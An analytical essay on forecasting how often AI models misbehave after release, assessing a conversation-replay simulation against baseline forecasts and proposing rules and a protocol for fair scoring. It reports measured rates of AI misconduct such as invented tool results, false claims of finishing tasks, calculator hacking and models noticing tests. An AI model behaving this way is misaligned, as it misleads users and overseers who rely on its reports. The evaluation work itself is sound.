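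The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories, 11 for forbidden or harmful content and nine for conduct such as lying about tools. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence.

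Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect a test and behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of each group of conventional evaluations. This removes one of the reasons for simulated rates to differ from real ones.

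### Against the previous model's rate

The results don't support the first of three preregistered hypotheses, that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline. The simulation had a lower log loss than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.66, so a forecaster with no advantage over the baseline would do at least this well about two times in three.

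Harassment shows how the baseline can win. The grader flagged 63.4 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted 36.5, and GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0. For rare events, the difference between the two log losses per 100,000 replies is very nearly

> 63.4 × ln(56.0 / 36.5) − (56.0 − 36.5) = 27.1 − 19.5 = 7.6

The baseline gains 27.1 because it gave the flagged replies a higher probability. It loses 19.5 because it gave all the other replies a slightly lower probability of being harmless. Its net advantage in this category is 7.6.

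The table gives the same calculation for every category. All figures are per 100,000 replies, and a positive difference means that the previous rate was the better predictor.

| Category | Measured | Simulation | Previous rate | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
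| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Claims of first-hand experience | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 | +6.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | +3.4 |
| False claims to have finished a task | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 | +0.9 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | −0.01 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | −0.1 |
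| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −0.4 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | −0.8 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| False claims of background work | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 | −1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | −1.9 |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 | −4.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
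| Misstated or invented tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |

The differences add up to 64.6 in favour of the previous rate. Fabricated facts, calculator hacking and tool results account for most of this total, and the other 17 categories together contribute about 5. After subtracting the loss of a perfect forecast, the simulation's skill score against the previous rate is about −38 per cent. Without fabricated facts, it would be about +21 per cent. Because one category can reverse the result, 20 categories are too few to show that the previous rate is generally better.

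Two other figures make the simulation look more impressive than this comparison does. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error was about 1.5 for both the simulation and the previous rate. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, again across three releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rate. Both correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and the previous year's figures already show those differences.

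The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its prediction was closer to the measured rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker result in those nine to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true change is small.

Large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. Choosing these 11 categories afterwards also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because it predicts the previous rate and so its error always equals the factor by which the rate changed. A forecaster who moved each previous rate slightly up or down by coin toss would beat the baseline in about half of the categories, and would beat it in at least eight about one time in nine. The simulation did worse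 than the baseline on calculator hacking, emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions or mania. In all three, it predicted a rate below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose.

Averaging the two forecasts in each category would have given a total excess loss of about 123 per 100,000 replies, compared with 171 for the previous rate and 235 for the simulation. The average does well because the two forecasts' largest errors were in different categories. The previous rate was far too low for tool results, and the simulation was far too low for fabricated facts. The average is easy to calculate, but nobody registered it in advance, so it needs testing on another release.

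### Against prompts chosen to cause trouble

For the second hypothesis, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the regression on OpenAI's hard test conversations, which they call Challenging Prompts. This baseline exists for only nine of the content categories. The simulation had a lower loss in six of them, and the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.047.

The simulation's lead over the regression is less impressive than it looks, because the regression predicted poorly. GPT-5.4 passed every test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the regression predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in deployment. The measured rate was 11.4. For sexual content it predicted 53.9, about half the measured 110.2. Over the nine categories, the simulation's total loss was 54.9 per 100,000 lower than the regression's, but only 2.8 lower than that of the previous-rate baseline, which reuses GPT-5.2's figures.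 That baseline therefore achieved about 95 per cent of the simulation's improvement over the regression.

The simulation looks stronger when it predicts only whether a rate will rise or fall. The same nine categories give 27 such predictions across three changes of model.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
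| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates for the new and old models. If the simulation underestimates both rates by half, it still predicts the right direction, which may be why it predicts direction better than the rates themselves. Among the large changes, it got the direction wrong only for sexual content with GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 while the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

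Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts are ties on extremism, where no model ever failed the test. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining changes and Challenging Prompts on seven. The previous-rate baseline can't be scored here because it always predicts no change. An equally simple rule, always predicting a rise, would have been right for eight of the 13 large changes, one more than Challenging Prompts.

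Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, the release with outcome-blinded forecasts, and the simulation predicted the direction of all four correctly. Across all 20 categories and all three changes of model, it was right for 84 per cent of the large changes. This is good evidence that replaying conversations can reveal the direction of a large change, although several of these rates rose and fell together, so they aren't separate successes.

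The comparison with Challenging Prompts has received more attention than the one with the previous rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and standard tests 54 per cent, and doesn't mention the previous-rate baseline. In its announcement, OpenAI compares the simulation with the previous rate only for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

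### How the results changed after registration

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before GPT-5.4's release. However, OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March, and the measurement window, which began seven days after release, opened on 12 March. The first forecasts may therefore have come a day after the release, but this hardly matters because they still preceded every conversation used to score them.

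After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The categories, measurement window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests stayed the same.

The researchers then found two mistakes in their baselines. The code for the Challenging Prompts forecasts had an error, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, registering it as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

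The table shows the results at each stage. The differences are average losses per 100,000 replies, and negative values favour the simulation.

| Stage | Difference from previous rate | p-value | Difference from Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

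The copying error explains the whole change in the first comparison, from −7.8 in April to +3.2 in the final result. The simulation predicted a fabricated-fact rate of 127.2 and the measured rate was 322.3, so its excess loss was about 105 per 100,000 replies. The miscopied baseline of 74 has an excess loss of about 226, which made the simulation appear better by 121. With the correct baseline of 267.7, the excess loss is only 5, and the simulation is worse by about 100. The correction shifts this category by 221, or 11 when averaged over the 20 categories.

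The simulation never beat the previous rate by a statistically significant margin, but with the wrong figure the team could have reported an average lead that didn't exist. They found and corrected the mistake, which favoured their own method, and published the results from every stage.

The evidence for the second hypothesis also depends on the stage. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories, 69 matched or beat the simulation's result for the March forecasts, 3 for the April forecasts and 24 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts preceded the conversations, and their p-value was above 0.05. It seems fair to conclude that the simulation probably beats this regression,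 and that a new release would test this better than further analysis of GPT-5.4.

### Why some forecasts missed badly

The simulation's least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, the browser misuse first seen in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been too low by a factor of about three.

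To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of service. This splits each error into two factors:

> forecast / measured rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / measured rate)

The first two rates on the right both come from simulated replies by GPT-5.4, so the first factor measures the effect of changes in what users asked. The second factor compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces ChatGPT. The two errors can offset each other. If old conversations raise the rate by half and an unfaithful simulation halves it, the forecast is only 25 per cent too low.

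The biggest errors came mostly from the second factor. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and ChatGPT's own software, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But nobody can measure the improvement until the repaired version is used to forecast another release.

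Changes in what users ask could also become more important. All four models belong to the same series and ran in the same product, but if a new model comes with new tools, users will try things that don't appear in old conversations. The researchers also sampled from a long period of past use, and later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

A model that edits files or sends messages can't safely act on real systems before its release, so a simulation has to generate the results of its actions. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second language model to simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions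 in pairs and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator worked without these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the third model couldn't tell the sessions apart.

A simulation can be convincing in general and still produce the wrong misbehaviour rate because it gets one rare situation wrong. OpenAI provides more direct evidence about the rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

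The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so its errors affect what the rates mean more than the comparison with the baseline, unless it makes different mistakes on the two. The study also left out some traffic, such as business accounts, and can't show whether the forecasts hold there.

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. This would not help if the failure depends on a new tool, because no old conversation could involve it.

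The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that threshold would occur about 20 times on average and would have a 99.5 per cent chance of occurring at least ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as predicted.

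How useful this is depends on that assumption. The evidence for it comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. A subtler behaviour could occur far more than ten times without the audit flagging it as new.

### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

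Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on the public WildChat dataset were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to settle a close comparison between two models.

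Errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others, a difference that the averages obscure. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the closest to work with tools. They include lying about tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they offer few chances for failures that arise in long tasks.

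Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error across the misconduct categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, plausibly because the chain of thought is where signs of uncertainty might appear.

### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

Developers can also publish forecasts in the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives simulated rates for the 11 content categories, dated a week before the measurement window opened. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies would not break its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. These forecasts come from the same simulation, before the April improvements.

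In ten of 11 categories, the card's forecasts were lower than the rates Williams and colleagues later measured. The card's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.9, compared with about 1.6 for the April forecasts and 1.5 for using the previous rate as the forecast. For sexual content, the card's forecast was 47 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 110. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10 and the measured rate was 32.

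OpenAI printed GPT-5.2's rates alongside the forecasts, which were lower in eight of the 11 categories, implying that misbehaviour would become rarer in those. It became more common in eight of the 11, and the implied direction was right for only four. The card seems to compare a simulated rate for the new model with a measured rate for the old one. If so, a simulation that underestimates the rates will predict improvements that don't happen. The comparison with the later study is inexact because some of the figures for GPT-5.2 differ, such as the rate for hate, which is 27 per 100,000 in the card and 18 in the study.

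In the card, OpenAI staff also judged from the simulated rates that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. After the release, misstated and invented tool results became about three times as common, and extremist content more than five times as common, though it remained rare. OpenAI set no threshold for "very significant", so it is impossible to say whether these increases qualify. A prediction that no category would more than double, made with 80 per cent confidence, would have been easy to score and would have proved wrong.

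OpenAI is more cautious in the next system card, for GPT-5.5, calling the simulation "still experimental" and warning that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The simulation forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000. The previous-rate baseline would be 63.4, the rate measured for GPT-5.4. The simulation's harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 1.74, so a third forecast, which assumes the same bias for GPT-5.5, would be about 97. A measured rate from the same grader would show which of the three was closest.

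OpenAI's staff openly doubted the simulation in one category, where its results pointed to GPT-5.5 fabricating facts more often than GPT-5.4. They said the software that removes personal details may cause false positives in this category, perhaps to a different degree for each model. This may be a broken-leg case, since the staff know the software. But the simulation's most serious underestimate for GPT-5.4, in terms of total loss, was in the same category, so discounting a predicted rise could also be a mistake. The staff gave no rate of their own, so GPT-5.5's measured rate can be used to score the simulation but not their correction.

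## Conditions for a fair comparison

Even if OpenAI's staff had published their own forecast for every category alongside the simulation's, whether they beat the previous-rate baseline would have depended partly on factors unrelated to their judgement, such as which questions counted, what information each forecast could use and who graded the replies.

### Who picks the questions

Anyone who knows the results can make either side win by choosing the questions. In OpenAI's study, the simulation beat the previous rate on tool results, needless requests for confirmation, hate, violent wrongdoing and reasoning that mentions being tested. It lost on fabricated facts, calculator hacking, concealed uncertainty, harassment and claims of first-hand experience. A test on either list of five alone would give the winner a p-value of 1/32.

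A list of behaviours to predict can be skewed unintentionally. After a release, people remember what went wrong, so a list based on incident reports consists mostly of behaviours whose rates changed, which puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage. The expert is at a disadvantage if the list consists of behaviours whose rates hardly ever change.

Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of AI forecasters. Some researchers use news articles to write questions about past events, and these articles mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the dataset's questions are like this.

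The date of scoring can also skew a list of questions. Suppose a team asks in January whether each of 20 new kinds of misbehaviour will appear by December, and in June it scores the questions that already have answers. A question can resolve "yes" in any month but "no" only in December, so every question scored in June has the answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published forecasting set had settled early in this way. They recommend using only questions whose possible answers can all be checked by the scoring date.

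Someone other than the expert and the builder of the baseline should choose the questions, and should finish before any results exist. The simplest fair list is every category the team already tracks. If that list is too long, a random sample from it favours neither side. Chan points out that someone who understands how a model behaves in one use may not understand how it behaves in another, so the list should also cover the uses where a mistake would do the most harm.

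### The forecaster's dilemma

If people check forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. Six scientists and a government official stood trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

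Suppose a team has 100 claims that some kind of misbehaviour will at least double, and ten come true. An expert gave 20 of the claims a 40 per cent chance, and eight of those came true. The expert gave the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and two of those came true. An alarmist colleague gave every claim a 95 per cent chance.

| Average Brier score | All 100 claims | Only the ten that came true |
|---|---|---|
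| Expert | 0.068 | 0.48 |
| Base rate of 10 per cent | 0.090 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist | 0.81 | 0.0025 |

The expert was perfectly calibrated and had a skill of 25 per cent against the base rate. If a review covers only the ten bad outcomes, the alarmist looks almost infallible, and the expert's apparent skill rises to 41 per cent, which is unfair to the baseline.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that forecasters could see and a more variable part that they could not. The ideal forecaster stated the visible part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the largest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12. Extreme outcomes usually need some bad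 luck that nobody could have foreseen, so even ideal forecasts look too low when we examine only those cases. For example, when the outcome was 2, the ideal forecast averaged only 0.67.

The remedy is to sort cases by the forecasts rather than the outcomes. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, does this by calculating each question's difficulty from the forecasts alone. In OpenAI's results, the simulation beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If we instead select the categories in which the two forecasts differed by at least that factor, which a team could have done before the release, there are eight, and each forecast did better in four.

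Teams that care most about high rates can also use a score that emphasises them, such as a weighted continuous ranked probability score. It counts only claims about values above a threshold, but includes every case, even those where the rate turned out low. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it again ranked the ideal forecaster first, with a score of 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575.

Chan sees a similar danger in penalising developers more heavily for underestimating a model's capabilities, since they could respond by overestimating them. He suggests looking for consistent overestimates across several prediction evaluations and marking down forecasts that rest on vague reasoning.

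### The same cut-off date

The expert and the baseline should have access to the same information. If the baseline uses data up to Monday and the expert submits her forecast on Friday, she benefits from any test results released on Wednesday. The baseline benefits if its builder fits it later to corrected data. For example, a trend line compared with time-horizon forecasts from February 2026 must use the figures METR had published by then, not its March corrections.

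Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) applied this rule strictly in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, which combined language models' forecasts with outside ones. For each question, they fitted their formula only to earlier questions whose answers were already available. They also used US economic statistics as they stood on the forecast date.

Search engines and language models make cut-off dates harder to enforce. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the search to pages from before December 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A baseline built with such tools after the release may therefore contain hints about the outcome, even if its builder never looked for them.

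Two forecasts with the same cut-off date can still rest on different information. For example, an expert may have read the new model's replies, which the previous-rate baseline doesn't use. Comparing the two is fair if the company wants to know whether asking her is worthwhile, but it can't show whether an advantage comes from her judgement or from having read the replies. To test her judgement, the team needs a second baseline that uses the same material, such as a regression on the new model's test results.

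### Replacing the baseline or improving it

An expert who scores worse than the baseline may still know something the baseline leaves out. OpenAI's simulation scored worse than the previous rate, but the average of the two would have scored better than either. Tiwari and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecaster's replacement advantage (how much better she does than the existing forecast) from her combination value (how much the existing forecast improves when mixed with hers).

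Let g be the baseline's probability, f the expert's and y the outcome (1 or 0). A mixture moves the baseline some fraction λ of the way towards the expert:

> mixture = g + λ(f − g)
>
> best λ = −M/A, which lowers the Brier score by M²/A

A is the average of (f − g)², which measures how much the expert and the baseline disagree. M is the average of (f − g)(g − y), which is negative if the expert tends to depart from the baseline in the direction of the outcome. If M is zero, the expert's disagreements are unrelated to the baseline's errors, and mixing the two forecasts doesn't help.

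For example, suppose the baseline gives ten claims a 40 per cent chance each, and four come true. The expert gives five of them 90 per cent, of which three come true, and the other five 10 per cent, of which one comes true. She scores 0.25, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.24, so her forecasts shouldn't replace it. But A is 0.17 and M is −0.08, so the best λ is 0.47, and the mixture scores 0.20. It beats the baseline because the expert, though overconfident, could tell likely claims from unlikely ones. A real test has to take λ from earlier questions, because fitting it to the same ten outcomes overstates how well the mixture predicts.

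Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions about world events. Each question already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of these outside forecasts, but combining all the sources gave a score 3.35 per cent better than the outside forecasts alone (95 per cent range 1.8 to 4.9). On 1,173 later, held-out questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance. The study shows that a weaker forecaster can be useful, but it included no safety staff, so it doesn't show whether their forecasts are useful.

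The order in which forecasters see information also affects the results. When the researchers showed the models the outside forecast first, the models' own forecasts became slightly more accurate, but the value of combining them with the outside forecast fell by half. The models' answers also moved closer to the outside forecast, probably because they were partly copying it.

A team should collect two forecasts from each expert. The expert makes the first without seeing the baseline, which shows whether she could replace the baseline. She then sees it and may revise her forecast, which shows whether she can improve on it in practice.

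### A baseline fixed in advance

The team should name one main baseline before seeing the scores and label any others as secondary. Anyone who picks the baseline afterwards can usually get the result they want. Suppose an expert is compared with five baselines that are all as good as she is in the long run, so only luck separates their scores. She has a one in six chance of beating the best-scoring baseline and a five in six chance of beating the worst-scoring one.

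The main baseline should be the best simple forecast that the team could have used without the expert. Even odds would be too easy to beat for a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of cases. A forecast with a known but uncorrected bias is also too easy to beat, though this is less obvious. Tiwari and colleagues first recalibrated the outside forecasts using past outcomes, so that the language models would not be credited with an improvement that recalibration alone could produce.

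Fixing the settings in advance matters on the expert's side too. Tiwari and colleagues did this for their mixing formula, then checked how other settings would have performed. The best would have raised the measured gain by only about 4 per cent. With 20 questions instead of 5,000, the temptation to choose settings after seeing the results would be greater, because luck makes some settings look much better than others.

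Someone with no stake in the result should also check the baseline's numbers, since OpenAI's team at first miscopied one and the error favoured its own method.

### Blind grading

A language model that grades replies has no access to the forecasts unless someone includes them in its instructions. But the forecasts can still influence the results through the people who write those instructions, settle doubtful cases and decide whether to repeat a run after a strange result. For example, someone who predicted less flattery may judge a borderline compliment to be merely polite.

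Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology. In each pair, only one team had recorded its data blind, without knowing which subjects had received which treatment. Effects were about 27 per cent larger on average in the experiments without blinding. The two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways, but Holman and colleagues also cite an early experiment that is less open to this objection. Students who believed their rats had been bred to solve mazes well recorded better performance than students who believed theirs had been bred to solve them badly, although all the rats were ordinary and randomly assigned.

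Blinding seems to matter most when grading requires judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of medical research, found almost no effect from unblinded assessors when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but found exaggerated benefits when it analysed subjective outcomes separately. A team with limited time should therefore prioritise blinding its judgements of flattery over blinding its checks of whether a tool returned a result.

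A blind grader can still favour one side if it makes different mistakes on the old and new models. In a hypothetical case, the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but the grader wrongly flags it more often because of its style.

| Per 100,000 replies | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 50 |
| True cases that the grader catches | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 20 | 100 |
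| Measured rate | 110 | 145 |

An expert who correctly expects the behaviour to halve predicts a measured rate of 55, but the previous-rate baseline of 110 scores better. Although the false alarms affect only 0.1 per cent of the new model's harmless replies, they outnumber the true cases when the behaviour is rare enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that about half of all flags are wrong when 0.1 per cent of content breaks a policy and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1 per cent.

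Statistical corrections for grader error exist, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a grader's errors on one model and applying them to another. In his comparison of two models on biology questions, doing so could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In the example above, reviewers could read all 255 flagged replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. They would find the 20 and 100 false alarms, but not the cases the grader missed. The team has to decide beforehand whether the outcome is the raw or the corrected rate.

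Forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions or decide which questions to cancel. If an expert and the baseline each win 10 of 20 questions, and the expert persuades her colleagues to cancel three of her losses as ambiguous, she wins 10 to 7. Whoever rules on an ambiguous case should see the written criteria and the evidence, but neither forecast. A cancelled question then counts for neither side.

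### Skipped questions and unequal difficulty

Suppose half the questions are easy, with an expected Brier score of 0.05 for a good forecaster, and half are hard, with 0.24. An expert who makes the same forecasts as the baseline but answers only the easy questions averages 0.05. The baseline answers every question and averages 0.145, so the expert appears far better.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a plain average score rewards forecasters for skipping uncertain questions. A forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.09 should skip every event with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, even if she knows the exact probability. For an event with a probability of 30 per cent, her expected score is 0.21 at best, which would worsen her average.

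When people have answered different questions, the scores need an adjustment for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the formula

> adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

With the numbers above, someone who scores 0.05 on the easy questions has an adjusted score of 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.145 = 0.145. A colleague who scores 0.20 on the hard questions has an adjusted score of 0.105, so she did better despite her worse raw score. One can measure a question's difficulty by the baseline's score on it.

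Sempere and Lawsen show that even if the score is an average advantage over the group, a forecaster should still skip any question on which she expects a smaller advantage than usual. The team can prevent this by filling in each blank and dividing by the full number of questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament that filled blanks with equal odds when a forecasting system submitted nothing. That would be harsh for rare misbehaviour, since one missed question could carry a penalty of 0.25. Filling blanks with the baseline's forecast is fairer, because the expert and the baseline then score the same on that question, and she gains nothing by skipping a question on which she expects to beat the baseline.

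### Luck among many forecasters

Imagine ten staff members who have no advantage over the baseline, so each has an even chance of beating it on any question. The chance that a particular person wins at least 14 of 20 questions is 5.8 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

> 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

if their results are independent. A company that announces "our best forecaster beat the baseline 14 times out of 20" may therefore have found nothing but luck. On the next 20 questions, that person should expect to win ten.

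Luck can also hide skill. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers coin tosses and a forecaster whose probabilities are always wrong by ten percentage points. Over 100 questions, this forecaster has a 16 per cent chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

Luck is more likely to decide the winner when a contest is large. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecasters never won. The most accurate forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Scores varied widely among the less accurate forecasters, a few of whom happened to err in the right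 direction on most questions.

Aldous models forecasters' errors as independent of each other, which he calls unrealistic for people who read the same evidence. When he removed the near-perfect forecasters, better forecasters won more often, though still less reliably than one might expect. He also quotes research on real tournaments whose top performers stayed accurate in later years, across hundreds of questions. Selecting good forecasters can therefore work, but the team has to test them on new questions. If it names its best forecaster after one release, only her results on later releases count as evidence of her skill.

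Averaging the experts' forecasts avoids having to pick a winner, but it gives the group the same kind of advantage that the public's combined forecasts had over the social scientists. As MacKay explains, the average forecast can't have a worse Brier score than the members do on average. A group forecast that beats the baseline therefore doesn't show that a typical member would, so a team should report both the group's result and the typical member's. If the experts can pool their forecasts, the baseline can reasonably average several formulas too, provided that someone fixes them in advance.

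### A protocol for a team of ten

One member coordinates, one builds the baseline, two review the grading and six make forecasts. The team follows these steps for one release.

1. **Questions.** Three weeks before the release, the coordinator lists every kind of misbehaviour that the team already tracks. For each one, the question is the rate per 100,000 replies between day 7 and day 21 after release.
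2. **Rules.** The coordinator files the resolution criteria, the grader's instructions, the log score, the statistical test and the rule for cancelling questions. The main baseline is the previous model's rate, measured with the same grader. A reviewer checks the copied figures.
3. **Information.** One week before the release, the six forecasters get the same folder, with past rates, test results and a random sample of the new model's replies. The baseline uses no data from after that date.
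4. **First forecasts.** Each forecaster works alone, gives a rate and an 80 per cent range for every question, and sends them only to the coordinator. The baseline's forecast fills any blanks.
5. **Second forecasts.** The coordinator reveals the baseline, but not the other members' forecasts. Each forecaster may revise her numbers and writes a sentence of explanation for every change. The coordinator files both sets before the release.
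6. **Grading.** After day 21, the grader labels a random sample of replies. The reviewers, who have seen no forecasts, check flagged replies from both models in random order and rule on ambiguous cases. If the company changed the model because of a forecast, the coordinator records which version each forecast was about.
7. **Scoring.** The coordinator compares the baseline with the average of the six first forecasts, with a typical member's score and with the average of the six second forecasts. The report covers all questions and all six people.
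8. **Next release.** The team keeps the same rules, because one release has too few independent questions to establish skill. It can use the first release to estimate how far to move the baseline towards the experts, and the second to test that mixture.

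## When a prediction leads to a fix

The coordinator in this protocol records which version of the model each forecast was about, because a good warning may lead people to fix the model before release. The predicted behaviour then never appears, and the forecaster looks wrong because they acted on her warning.

Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives each of ten behaviours a 60 per cent chance of appearing in a new model. The team believes her and fixes all ten, and none appears. Her Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, while a baseline that gives each behaviour 1 per cent scores 0.0001. If the team had ignored her, about six of the ten would have appeared, and she would have scored 0.24 against the baseline's 0.59.

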